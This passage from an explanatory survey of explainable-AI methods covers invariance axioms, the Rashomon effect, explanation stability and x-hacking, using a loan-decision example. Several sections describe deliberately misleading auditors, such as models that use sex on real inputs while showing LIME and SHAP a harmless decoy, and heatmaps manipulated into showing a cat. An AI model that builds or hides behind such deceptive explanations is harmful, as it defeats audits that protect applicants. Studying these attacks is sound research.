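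Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, propose a more substantive rule, which is to prefer the reason that covers the most possible cases. In their example, a classifier outputs 1 for anyone who is a woman or is pregnant. For a pregnant woman, either fact is sufficient for that output, but only women can be pregnant, so being a woman covers more cases and makes the pregnancy redundant. The rule doesn't always select a single reason. Low income and recent default, for example, cover equally many cases if no such constraint links them.

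Finding these explanations can take a lot of computation. For an arbitrary classifier, checking that a set of values is sufficient is co-NP-complete, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. For decision trees, there are polynomial-time methods. Checking a candidate reason against a dataset instead of every possible input is fast, but the reason may then fail on inputs outside the dataset. In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) look for small sets of pixels that preserve an image's label when everything else is masked. They prove that such explanations are equivalent to abductive ones in their setting, and their approximate search took about six seconds per image.

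### Recoding the inputs

Implementation invariance only applies to models that read their inputs in the same way. Suppose the bank starts to record income as the difference from 50 thousand dollars and adjusts its model to compensate. The old and new models are not functionally equivalent, because an entry of 30 used to mean 30 thousand dollars and now means 80 thousand. Every applicant still gets the same score, though, so it would be strange if the reasons changed. *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) uses the term input invariance for the requirement that explanations stay the same after such a shift.

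They study the case in which the recoding adds a constant *m* to every input. A unit in the first layer of a neural network computes wᵀx + b before its nonlinearity. If the constant term *b* becomes b − wᵀm, then

$$w^\top(x+m)+(b-w^\top m)=w^\top x+b$$

so every later quantity in the network is the same as before. The weights haven't changed either, so the gradient is also the same. Gradient times input is not. If the bank's model adds 2 points per thousand dollars, an applicant who earns 80 thousand gets 160 points for income under the old coding and 60 under the new.

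Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on images whose pixels ran from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and it classified 98.3% of digits correctly. They then made a second network for pixels from −1 to 0 by changing only the constants in the first layer. In further tests, they shifted the pixels by a picture instead of a single number, first a checkerboard and then a hand-drawn cat.

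| Explainer | All pixels shifted by −1 | Shifted by a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same heatmap | Same heatmap |
| Gradient times input | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | Different | Different |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of the darkest pixel value | Same heatmap | Different |
| LRP | Different | Different |
| PatternAttribution | Same heatmap | Same heatmap |

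The explainer PatternAttribution takes its reference point from how the data vary, which a constant shift doesn't affect. SmoothGrad averages another explainer's results, and it passes or fails the test just as that explainer does.

The cat shows how far someone could exploit this weakness. For a chosen image x and a desired heatmap ŝ, they set

$$m=\frac{\hat s}{\partial f/\partial x}-x$$

pixel by pixel, so that multiplying the gradient by the shifted image x + m gives ŝ. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction to keep the digit visible. The network still recognised the digit, but the heatmaps from every method marked "Different" in the right-hand column visibly showed a cat. A person would notice a cat in a heatmap. Kindermans and colleagues worry that nobody would notice a comparable manipulation in a model for sound or text.

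With integrated gradients, the inconsistency comes more from how the user specifies the baseline than from the method itself. A baseline of zeros is a black image in the old coding and a white one in the new, so the two heatmaps compare the input with different images. If the user recodes the baseline along with the input, a constant shift changes neither the difference between them nor the gradients along the path, so the scores agree. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use this property, under the name "affine scale invariance", as one of the axioms that characterise integrated gradients. Setting the baseline to the darkest pixel value fails under the checkerboard recoding because the recoded black image is itself a checkerboard, while the rule still gives a uniform image. The problem can still arise in practice because a user who accepts a default of zero may not know how the software has coded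 the data.

A method that passes this test for shifts can still fail it for other recodings. If the bank records income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the gradient for income shrinks by a factor of 1,000, so a ranking of features by plain gradient depends on the units of measurement. Gradient times input stays the same, as do integrated gradients if the baseline is converted to the same units.

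### Scores before and after the softmax

A classifier with several classes usually computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so no probability changes, even if the amount varies from input to input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that one can alter the gradient of a logit at will. Adding a function q(x) to all the logits changes the gradient of each to ∇zᵢ + ∇q but leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged. They conclude that individual logit gradients are "meaningless on their own".

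Suppose a model has the logits 2d + h for refusing an application and d − h for accepting it, where *d* measures debt and *h* measures how short the credit history is. The gradient of the refusal logit is (2, 1), which ranks debt first. Adding 5h to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 6), which ranks credit history first, but leaves every applicant's probability of refusal unchanged. That probability depends only on the difference between the logits, d + 2h, so the original gradient ranked the features in the wrong order.

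Training does not rule out such shifts. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that training does not push a softmax classifier to develop any systematic relationship between an image's content and a shift common to all its logits. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an attack in which a small change to an image classifier alters the heatmaps computed from its logits but not those computed from its probabilities.

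Explaining the probability solves the problem but makes all the scores tiny when the model is very confident. With two classes, the gradient of a probability *p* is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, and that factor is about 0.001 when the model is 99.9% certain. The order of the scores is still right. Explaining the difference between two logits avoids both problems, but with more than two classes, the user has to choose which class to compare with. That choice, like the choice of a baseline, should depend on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

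Whether logit gradients violate implementation invariance depends on what counts as the model's output. If the output is the logits, the two loan models compute different functions and their explanations should differ. If it is the probabilities, the models are equivalent and their explanations should agree. For a bank that decides by the probability of default, the probabilities are the natural choice of output.

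### When the steps are what matters

Two models can compute the same function by different steps, and explanations of those steps should then differ. One model might apply a rule about debt, while another looks up each applicant in an enormous table that agrees with the rule in every case. Implementation invariance requires an explanation method to give both models the same explanations, which seems to hide an important difference in how they work.

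Decision trees show that the steps can matter in practice. McTavish and colleagues note that a tree is both a classifier and a particular way of evaluating one. If an applicant's income is unknown and her credit record is bad, the record-first tree from the loan example rejects her at once, while the income-first tree cannot proceed past its first question. The order also affects cost when each answer requires something expensive, such as a medical scan.

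Part of this objection no longer holds if "unknown" counts as a possible value of a feature. The two trees then give different outputs for some inputs, so they are no longer functionally equivalent and the axiom doesn't apply. The point about cost remains, since one tree may require a scan that the other doesn't, even though both reach the same decision.

The usual reply is that an account of the model's steps serves a different purpose. The refused applicant wants to know which facts about her led to this output and what she would have to change to get a different one, and the answer depends only on the function. An engineer who wants to repair the model needs to know how its parts work, which is what researchers who trace circuits inside networks study. Sundararajan and colleagues accept this division and say that their work does not address "the logic employed by the network".

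DeepLIFT's scores of (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1) reflect a real difference in where the two networks apply their threshold. But nobody could work that out from the scores, which appear to measure how much x₁ and x₂ matter. An explainer meant to describe a network's steps should do so explicitly.

The reply also has a drawback for defenders of the axiom. Any explainer that satisfies the axiom must return the same scores for two models that compute the same function, so an auditor can't use integrated gradients or marginal Shapley values to tell whether a model has learned a rule or memorised a table.

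## Models that agree only on the data or only in accuracy

Functional equivalence is a strict condition because it requires models to agree even on inputs that nobody will ever submit. Models that a bank would treat as interchangeable usually meet a looser condition. They may agree on every realistic applicant but not on impossible ones, come from two runs of the same training code, or only be about equally accurate. The looser the condition, the more the models can differ in how they work, and the harder it is to justify requiring identical explanations.

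### Agreement on realistic inputs

Suppose a bank always issues a savings account and a debit card together. Let x₁ = 1 for customers with an account and x₂ = 1 for customers with a card, so that x₁ = x₂ in every record. The models *f* = x₁ and *g* = x₂ give the same output for every customer, so no test on the bank's records can tell them apart. But *f* ignores the card and *g* ignores the account, so the gradient is (1, 0) for *f* and (0, 1) for *g*, and both explanations are correct.

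Many other models also fit these records. For any number *c*, the model

$$h_c = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

makes the same predictions, because the bracket is zero for every customer. Its gradient is (1 + c, −c). With c = 9 that is (10, −9), which suggests that having a card counts heavily against an applicant. If half of all customers have both products, the marginal Shapley values for one of them are 5 and −4.5. The conditional values are 0.25 and 0.25 whatever *c* is, the same as in the example from Janzing and colleagues. In general, models that agree on all realistic inputs get the same conditional Shapley values, even when some of the credit goes to a feature that one of the models never uses. An explainer therefore can't both identify the feature a model uses and give the same scores to all models that agree on the data.

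Similarly, a classifier's decisions barely constrain the gradient of its score. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove that for any two-class classifier, another exists that makes the same decision on every input but whose score has almost any chosen gradient, except very close to the decision boundary. The second classifier's score is an unrelated bounded function with a constant added to make it positive wherever the original classifier outputs yes, and a constant subtracted to make it negative everywhere else. These shifts don't change the function's gradient on either side of the boundary.

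For example, suppose a bank refuses anyone whose debt ratio *d* is above 0.5, and let *p* be the length of the credit history, with both features scaled from 0 to 1. A model whose score is p + 1 above that threshold and p − 2 below it, with a steep ramp in between, refuses the same people. Away from the ramp, its gradient attributes the score entirely to *p*, which has no effect on any decision. Integrated gradients do better. On a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises by 4 points, and they attribute 3 of those to debt because the path crosses the ramp.

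### Models built to mislead explainers

In 2020, Slack and colleagues attacked LIME and SHAP by exploiting the fact that models can agree on real data but differ elsewhere. Both explainers query the model on artificial inputs, many of which don't resemble any real case. A dishonest bank could build a model that decides real applications by sex but responds to artificial inputs as if it used some harmless feature. The explainer then attributes the model's decisions to the harmless feature, although the model still decides real applications by sex. Also in 2020, Anders and colleagues studied ways to change a model's inner workings without changing its outputs.

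These attacks are a problem for any explainer that queries unrealistic inputs, because the model's behaviour on those inputs can determine the explanation even though it affects no customer. The problem also applies to models that were not designed to mislead, since their outputs on such inputs are extrapolations. Critics of marginal Shapley values raise this objection.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, replicated the attack of Slack and colleagues with ten models trained on credit and crime data. They tested whether measures of explanation quality would give a better score to the true explanation, which names the protected trait, than to one that names the decoy. Two common measures, which change some features and record how far the output moves, failed for three and seven of the models respectively.

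Their own measure, AXE, uses only real cases. For each case, it takes the explanation's top features, finds the other cases most similar on those features alone, and checks whether the model's outputs for these neighbours predict its output for the case. AXE scored the true explanation higher than the decoy for all ten models. For one German Credit model, the scores were 1.00 and 0.68.

However, AXE can't distinguish *f* from *g*, because the account and the card predict both models' outputs equally well. Rawal and colleagues want explanations to differ when models use different mechanisms and not to depend on behaviour away from realistic data, but these two principles conflict for *f* and *g*.

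### Training the same model again

Two networks trained with different random seeds may give different outputs even on real cases, but some authors still extend the term "implementation invariance" to them. Nauta and Seifert (2023), in *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, propose testing implementation invariance by comparing models trained from different starting weights or on reordered data. Such models generally compute different functions, so the axiom doesn't require their explanations to match.

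Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measured how much explanations change under retraining. They trained each type of model several times, varying only the seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). For each pair of trained models *a* and *b*, they collected the explanations of many images and trained a simple classifier to guess which model an explanation came from. If M is the accuracy of that classifier and α the number of pairs, consistency is

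$$C = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{(a,b)} 2\,\bigl|M_{(a,b)}-0.5\bigr|$$

The pair counts as fully consistent if the classifier can only guess, which gives an M of 0.5, and as fully inconsistent if the classifier is always right. The table gives results for SHAP on handwritten digits and on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid in the lungs.

| Model | Task | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
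| Support vector machine | Digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Network with two hidden layers | Digits | 98% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | Digits | 99% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | Digits | 99% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |
| Ensemble of three DenseNets | X-rays | 81% | 0.34 |

A consistency of 0.33 means the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. On the X-rays, the explanations differed in the background as well as in the lungs and heart. Watson and colleagues suspect that each network had learned its own accidental patterns.

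A small difference between networks could produce the zero for ResNet18. If one network gave slightly higher scores to a corner of every image, a classifier could separate the two sets of heatmaps perfectly, though a doctor would see no difference. Conversely, two networks could give different reasons for every image but the same mix of reasons overall, and the classifier would struggle to separate them. The support vector machine's high score is unsurprising because its training problem has essentially one solution, which the seed and the order of the data hardly affect, so this consistency doesn't show that the machine relies on better evidence.

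Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, ask for similar explanations only when both models are right. They divide the data into five parts and train five models, each without one of the parts. For every image, they measure the distance δ between the explanation from the model that never saw it in training and the explanation from each of the others. The set S⁼ contains the distances for pairs of models that both classify the image correctly, and S^≠ those for pairs in which only one does. Mean generalizability is then

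$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\Bigl(1+\frac{1}{|S^{=}|}\sum_{\delta\in S^{=}}\delta\Bigr)^{-1}$$

which is 1 when the explanations of correct models are identical. An average distance of 0.25 gives 0.8. The second measure, relative consistency or ReCo, looks for a threshold γ that separates the two sets:

$$\mathrm{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\;\bigl[\,P(S^{=}\mid\delta\le\gamma)+P(S^{\neq}\mid\delta>\gamma)\,\bigr]-1$$

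The first probability is the share of distances up to γ that come from S⁼, and the second is the share of larger distances that come from S^≠. ReCo is 1 if explanations are always closer when both models are right than when one is wrong.

ReCo assumes that models with conflicting answers should have different explanations. This isn't always reasonable, since one model may accept an applicant because of her income and another refuse her because of it. Fel and colleagues also chose a distance of one minus the absolute value of Spearman's coefficient, so a ranking and its exact reverse count as the same explanation.

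They found that the type of network mattered a lot. On small photographs, they compared ordinary ResNets with 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. Accuracy was similar, but with the 1-Lipschitz networks ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.11 to 0.60 for integrated gradients. It fell for only one of the seven explainers, Grad-CAM++, from 0.49 to 0.24.

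Fel and colleagues also deliberately damaged some networks by adding noise to up to 30% of the layers or training on up to 30% wrong labels. MeGe and ReCo fell, while a standard fidelity score hardly changed. A fidelity score should behave this way, because an explanation can be faithful to a bad model. MeGe and ReCo assess the model and the explainer together, so a low value doesn't show which one is causing the problem.

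Training models to agree on the data does not ensure that their explanations agree. According to *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025), Müller and colleagues (2023) trained models from different starting points to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset and still found significant disagreement between the explanations.

### Word scores in language models

A research group in Louvain has studied the same effect in language models that classify texts, where an explanation gives each word a relevance score. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) points out that a developer can't sensibly tune the training seed, because nothing distinguishes one seed's randomness from another's, so the only way to find a good seed is to try them all.

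In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025) looked for a suitable way to measure the variation. A signal-to-noise ratio for each word doesn't properly reflect the words' relative relevance. Correlating each model's scores with the average explanation captures this, but misses absolute differences in a single word's score. They recommend the correlation for comparing many designs and box plots for examining one.

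In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) used the correlation to find out when explanations vary most. For each task, they fine-tuned 200 copies of a language model with different seeds, kept those whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only texts that all the remaining copies classified the same way. They used a deterministic form of LRP, so differences between explanations came from training.

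In the simplest task, every ten-word sentence contained either "John" or "James", and the models had to tell which. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and gave high relevance only to the name. Shuffling the words in each sentence made the explanations slightly less stable. In another task, a random word replaced "James". The models still classified every sentence correctly, but the correlation fell to about 0.7 for sentences without "John".

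The disagreement here probably comes from the format of the explanation. The reason for the classification is that "John" is absent, but LRP can score only words that are present. It therefore assigns the scores to other words, and the seed influences which ones.

A correlation of 0.7 with the average also overstates how well two individual models agree, because averaging cancels much of the variation between models. If every pair of explanations has the same correlation *r*, the correlation of one explanation with the average of many others is about √r. A correlation of 0.7 with the average then corresponds to about 0.5 between two models, which is the relevant figure when replacing one model with another.

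The largest differences were between realistic tasks. Explanations were more stable for models that sorted scientific abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for models that sorted French press articles into news and opinion. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts contain more words that indicate their category, but the articles were also longer and in another language.

### Ensembles as a remedy

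If single models vary, one can train several and combine them. Black and colleagues began with the German Credit data, where networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of the five features that mattered most to a decision. Two random lists of five from the data's 20 attributes would share 1.25 on average.

Their selective ensemble trains *n* models with different seeds and takes a vote. It outputs the winning class only if a statistical test rules out a near-tie between the top two classes, and otherwise it abstains. With ten models and an error rate α of 5%, at least nine must agree in a two-class problem, since an eight-to-two split has a p-value of 0.11. The ensemble then has a probability of at most α of outputting a different class from the one most models trained with the same recipe would predict. On seven datasets, ensembles of ten abstained on 1% to 5% of cases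 in most settings.

This guarantee covers only predictions, and the evidence for explanations is experimental. Black and colleagues found that ensembling doubled the agreement between feature attributions on average, whereas Watson and colleagues saw almost no gain on X-rays. The two results are compatible because the X-ray ensemble had three members, too few to average out much variation, and a classifier may still separate two sets of explanations after the differences between them have shrunk. The ensemble of ten ResNets did improve on a single ResNet.

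An ensemble's explanation describes the ensemble, which is fine if the ensemble makes the decisions. If a bank lets one network decide but reports the average explanation of ten networks, the explanation describes a different model from the one that made the decision.

Averaging also doesn't reveal which feature matters. Suppose training on the account and card data produces f = x₁ in 70% of runs and g = x₂ in the rest. A large ensemble then computes roughly 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, and a second large ensemble will have nearly the same explanation. But the data don't distinguish the two features, so the larger weight on x₁ comes entirely from the training recipe.

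### The Rashomon set

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that predict about equally well. It refers to a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici turned the idea into a definition in 2019, which Spieker and colleagues state as

$$\mathcal R(\epsilon)=\bigl\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathbb E[L(f(x),y)]\le \mathbb E[L(\tilde f(x),y)]+\epsilon\bigr\}$$

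Here 𝓕 is a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, L measures the error of a prediction, and f̃ is a reference model, usually the best one available. The Rashomon set contains every model whose expected error exceeds the reference model's by at most ε. In practice, researchers estimate the error on held-out data and search only part of the class.

Spieker and colleagues compared feature attributions across models that predict a car's next action from a description of the traffic around it. All 100 of their boosted-tree models and 32 of their 116 graph neural networks came within 5% of the best performance for their type. The attributions differed significantly among these models, and the researchers suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem. However, they tested only two kinds of model on one dataset, which is weak evidence for that conclusion.

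Fisher and colleagues use the set to replace a feature's single importance score with a range. They first define a model's reliance on feature *j* as the rise in its expected error when random values from other cases replace the feature's true values. Model class reliance is the interval between the lowest and highest reliance in the Rashomon set:

$$\Bigl[\min_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}_j(f),\ \max_{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon)}\mathrm{MR}_j(f)\Bigr]$$

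In the account and card example, suppose that customers with both products always repay and the others never do. Every model a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ with *a* between 0 and 1 then predicts perfectly. If half the customers have both products, a model's reliance, measured in squared error, is a²/2 on the account and (1 − a)²/2 on the card. Across these models, reliance on each feature therefore ranges from 0 to 0.5.

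A model that doesn't rely on one of these features must rely fully on the other, but the ranges, read separately, suggest that both might be irrelevant. Variable importance clouds, introduced by Dong and Rudin (2020), avoid this mistake by plotting the importance of all features together, with one point for each model. Other researchers report a distribution of importance over the Rashomon set, estimated on many resamples of the data. This is more informative than a range but requires deciding how much weight to give each model. Laberge and colleagues (2023) are stricter and keep a comparison between features only if every model in the set agrees on it.

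All these methods depend on ε and on which features the analyst has recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both problems with credit data on 10,459 people. When the share of a person's credit lines that carry a balance was the only feature in the analysis, it seemed important in every good model. Once other features were added, the range of its importance across good models included zero. A risk score from an outside agency remained important to every near-optimal model. But the best decision tree was only 71% accurate, and when Donnelly and colleagues admitted models with 68% accuracy, some did not rely on the agency's score. They conclude that features missing from the data, such as income, might easily replace it.

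### Gene panels and the hyperparameter grid

Cancer genomics researchers often train a classifier mainly to get a list of important genes. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2026) shows that a routine training choice, the strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights), can determine that list. Bensmail fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to tell tumours from normal tissue, using 100 regularization strengths on each of 100 splits of the data. This kind of model has a single best solution for a given split and strength, and the version of SHAP used was deterministic, so differences between SHAP explanations within a split came from the regularization alone.

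The mean accuracy of strongly and weakly regularized models differed by 0.21 percentage points, but their explanations ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was in the top 50 for strongly regularized models in 73 of the 100 splits and never for weakly regularized ones. CCK was in the top 50 in 2 splits for strongly regularized models and in 87 for weakly regularized ones.

Practitioners often try a grid of regularization strengths and average the explanations. Bensmail simulated this and compared each averaged panel of 50 genes with the models used to produce it. On average, a panel shared 41 genes with the closest single model, but which model was closest depended largely on where the practitioner had centred the grid (rank correlation 0.92 over 350 simulated practitioners). A conventional grid recovered about 3 of the 11 genes found only in the most strongly regularized models,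 while a grid centred on those models recovered about 9. For 43 of 50 practitioners, the panel combined genes from both ends of the regularization scale more fully than any model they had fitted.

The strongly regularized models were slightly more accurate in 96 of the 100 splits, so one could argue that their genes are the better answer. Bensmail follows a common convention in treating differences below one percentage point as negligible, but a stricter tolerance would have excluded some of the disagreement. In a second test, which doesn't depend on regularization, Bensmail reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged panel, and no gene in the panel appeared in all 20 refits.

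### Choosing a model for its explanation

A large choice of equally good models also makes it possible to pick one for the story it supports. Sharma and colleagues called this x-hacking in 2024. It is easiest with AutoML packages, which train many models automatically and usually return only the best. Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues (2026), in *Equally Good, Yet Different*, define a measure of the opportunity, explanation hackability:

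$$\mathrm{XHack}=1-\max_j\ \frac{\bigl|\{f\in\mathcal R(\epsilon): f\text{ ranks feature }j\text{ in its top }k\}\bigr|}{|\mathcal R(\epsilon)|}$$

If income is the most important feature in seven of ten near-optimal loan models and credit history is the most important in the other three, hackability for k = 1 is 0.3. Woźnica and colleagues compared the packages AutoGluon and H2O on 28 datasets. With AutoGluon, hackability was close to zero on most datasets when the tolerance was small. With H2O, it was markedly higher at every tolerance shown, although H2O's Rashomon sets were smaller.

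They conclude that H2O users run a considerably higher risk of x-hacking. The comparison isn't entirely even, because memory problems limited H2O to 20 models and the researchers computed feature importance differently for some of its networks.

A value of zero guarantees only that at least one feature is in every model's top *k*. It does not rule out manipulation, although Woźnica and colleagues interpret it that way. With *k* = 3, income could be in every loan model's top three, and the bank could still choose a model whose other two top features it preferred. The measure also cannot reach 1, although its definition suggests it can. Each model has *k* top features, so with *p* features in total, at least one feature must appear in at least *k*/*p* of the top lists, and the measure cannot exceed 1 − *k*/*p*. With 20 features and *k* = 3, the maximum is 0.85.

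### What the explanation is about

Whether it is a fault for equally good models to have different explanations depends on what the user wants to learn. An auditor deciding whether to approve a model wants to know about that particular model. Watson and colleagues describe pneumonia classifiers that learned to recognise a metal token that radiologists place on the X-ray. The token identified the hospital, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others. If a second classifier reached the same accuracy using the lungs in the image, an explainer that returned the same heatmap for both would hide the best reason to reject the first.

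Rawal and colleagues argue that explanations should bring out differences between models in a Rashomon set, and that common ways of scoring explanations discourage this. Some scores compare an explanation with a linear model's weights only by sign and rank. Any explanation then gets the same score for a model with weights (0.7, 0.3) as for one with weights (0.5, 0.3), although the first model relies relatively more on its first feature.

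A biologist may read a gene panel as a finding about tumours. If equally accurate models produce different panels, their accuracy on the data is not enough to show which genes matter, and presenting a single panel as the finding would overstate the evidence. The biologist therefore has good reason to ask for results that hold across the Rashomon set, and Leif Hancox-Li has defended this demand on philosophical grounds. Even complete agreement would not be proof, because every model in the set may lack the same variable, as Donnelly and colleagues warn.

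The refused loan applicant has a claim of both kinds. One model made the decision, and if it relied on her debt, a letter that gives debt as the reason is true. Paying down the debt will help her for as long as the bank keeps that model. United States law also supports giving that reason, since it requires the main factors behind the decision actually made. But she can reply that another equally accurate model would have refused her for her short credit history, or even accepted her. The bank's choice of model, rather than the data, made debt the reason, and the bank may have made that choice by accepting whichever random seed came first.

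The bank can address both concerns by giving its model's true reason and checking how many near-optimal models share it. If few do, the bank has to justify its choice of model on grounds other than accuracy. It might prefer models that use features applicants can change. Donnelly and colleagues suggest that, in the credit data, replacing the agency's score with more interpretable features would let a bank give applicants more useful feedback. As with a baseline, the bank should settle this preference before it sees any explanations. It also has to decide how long a reason stays valid. If it retrains its model every three months, an applicant may spend a year paying off debt and then be refused by a newer model for a different reason.

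## Similar inputs

Continuity is the requirement that similar inputs to one model receive similar explanations. Suppose a bank's model refuses two applicants whose applications differ only by a few dollars of income. If one is told the reason was debt and the other a short credit history, both will doubt the bank if they compare letters. Subhash and colleagues note that users often assume an explanation also applies to inputs they see as similar, so a sudden change can lead them to act on the wrong reason. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, add that an explanation meant to describe a model around a point should stay roughly the same near that point.

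### Measures of continuity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola look for the nearby input at which the explanation changes most in relation to the change in the input. With E(x) for the explanation of input *x*, their local Lipschitz estimate is

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{x'\in B_\epsilon(x)}\frac{\lVert E(x)-E(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

where B_ε(x) contains all inputs within distance ε of *x*. An estimate of 100 means that somewhere nearby the explanation moves 100 times as far as the input. There is no ideal value, so the figure is useful mainly for comparing explainers on the same model. For categorical data, where tiny changes make no sense, they take the maximum over real cases in the test set that lie within ε.

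In one study, LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs to a neural network. A practically invisible change to a photograph of a dog moved the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but gave a very different gradient heatmap. Overall, explainers that query the model on altered inputs were less stable than those based on gradients. Part of that gap may be run-to-run variance, which is magnified when the difference between explanations is divided by a small distance between inputs. If two runs of LIME differ by 0.1 and the inputs are 0.001 apart, the ratio is 100.

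Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and use max-sensitivity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x,r)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert E(x')-E(x)\rVert$$

Max-sensitivity is at most *r* times the largest Lipschitz ratio within the same radius. It stays finite whenever the scores are bounded, whereas the ratio can grow without limit for the gradient of a ReLU network. Yeh and colleagues point out that an explainer returning the same scores for every input has a perfect max-sensitivity of zero.

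Neither measure takes account of what the model does between the two inputs. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. Their relative output stability therefore divides by the change in the model's logits *h*:

$$\mathrm{ROS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{E(x)-E(x')}{E(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert h(x)-h(x')\rVert,\ \epsilon_{\min}\bigr)}$$

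The numerator is the percentage change in each feature's score, x′ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, and ε_min is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version, relative representation stability, divides by the percentage change in a hidden layer's activations. SmoothGrad was the most stable explainer on these measures, by 12.7% on average, in tests on three tabular datasets with 50 altered copies of each of 100 test cases.

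The result also depends on how the inputs are altered. Conti and colleagues report that Pawlicki tested SHAP with three kinds of change and found that shuffling values disturbed the scores more than adding Gaussian noise or inserting medians. However, shuffled values can be far from the originals, and continuity only requires explanations to be similar when inputs are close.

### When the model itself has a crease

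Suppose a bank computes one risk figure, x₁, from an applicant's debt and another, x₂, from her credit history, and uses the larger one, so its model is f = max(x₁, x₂). One applicant has the figures (1.00, 0.99) and another has (0.99, 1.00). The model's output is 1.00 for both. Only the larger figure affects the output, so the gradient is (1, 0) for the first applicant and (0, 1) for the second. Both gradients are correct, but they are 1.41 apart while the inputs are 0.014 apart, a ratio of 100.

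| Explainer | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.1 | 0.53, 0.47 | 0.47, 0.53 | 5.6 |
| Shapley values, baseline of zeros | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 | 1 |

The gradient jumps because the model's slope changes abruptly where x₁ = x₂. Closer to that boundary, the ratio rises without limit, while max-sensitivity stays at 1.41. Shapley values change smoothly because they also include what each figure would contribute without the other. But if the bank's letter lists only the top feature, it will still switch from debt for one applicant to credit history for the other.

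Relative output stability handles this case badly. The first applicant's score for credit history is zero, so its percentage change is undefined. The output hasn't changed, so the denominator is just a tiny constant chosen by the user. Dividing by the change in a hidden layer works better if the network computes the maximum as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. The ReLU unit then falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%, which reflects the network's switch from one figure to the other. In the functionally equivalent network ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁, the unit rises from 0, so the percentage change is again undefined.

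One can test an explainer on a linear model to find out whether a jump between explanations of similar inputs comes from the explainer or the model. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so if an explainer's estimate of the gradient changes between inputs, the explainer caused the change. For a complex model, one would have to compare the explanation with the quantity it is supposed to report. Subhash and colleagues note that both causes occur, since robustness depends partly on the model's curvature but explanations can also change faster than the model does.

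Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that whether an explainer should be steady when its model isn't depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone debugging a model needs to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones, so smoothing away the jump in the table would hide a real property of the model from them. Someone who wants to understand the phenomenon behind the data may want an explainer that is steadier than the model and ignores influences that come and go between neighbouring inputs.

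### Heatmaps altered by invisible changes

Experiments on image classifiers made this problem widely known. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, took 512 ImageNet photographs that the network SqueezeNet classified correctly. They searched for changes that altered the heatmap but not the predicted label, and changed no pixel value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search took 300 small steps, each in the direction that changed the heatmap most. One version lowered the scores of the top pixels, another moved the heatmap's centre, and a third shifted the scores towards a chosen region. For a photograph of a trailer truck, the third version moved the heatmap from the truck to a cloud above it.

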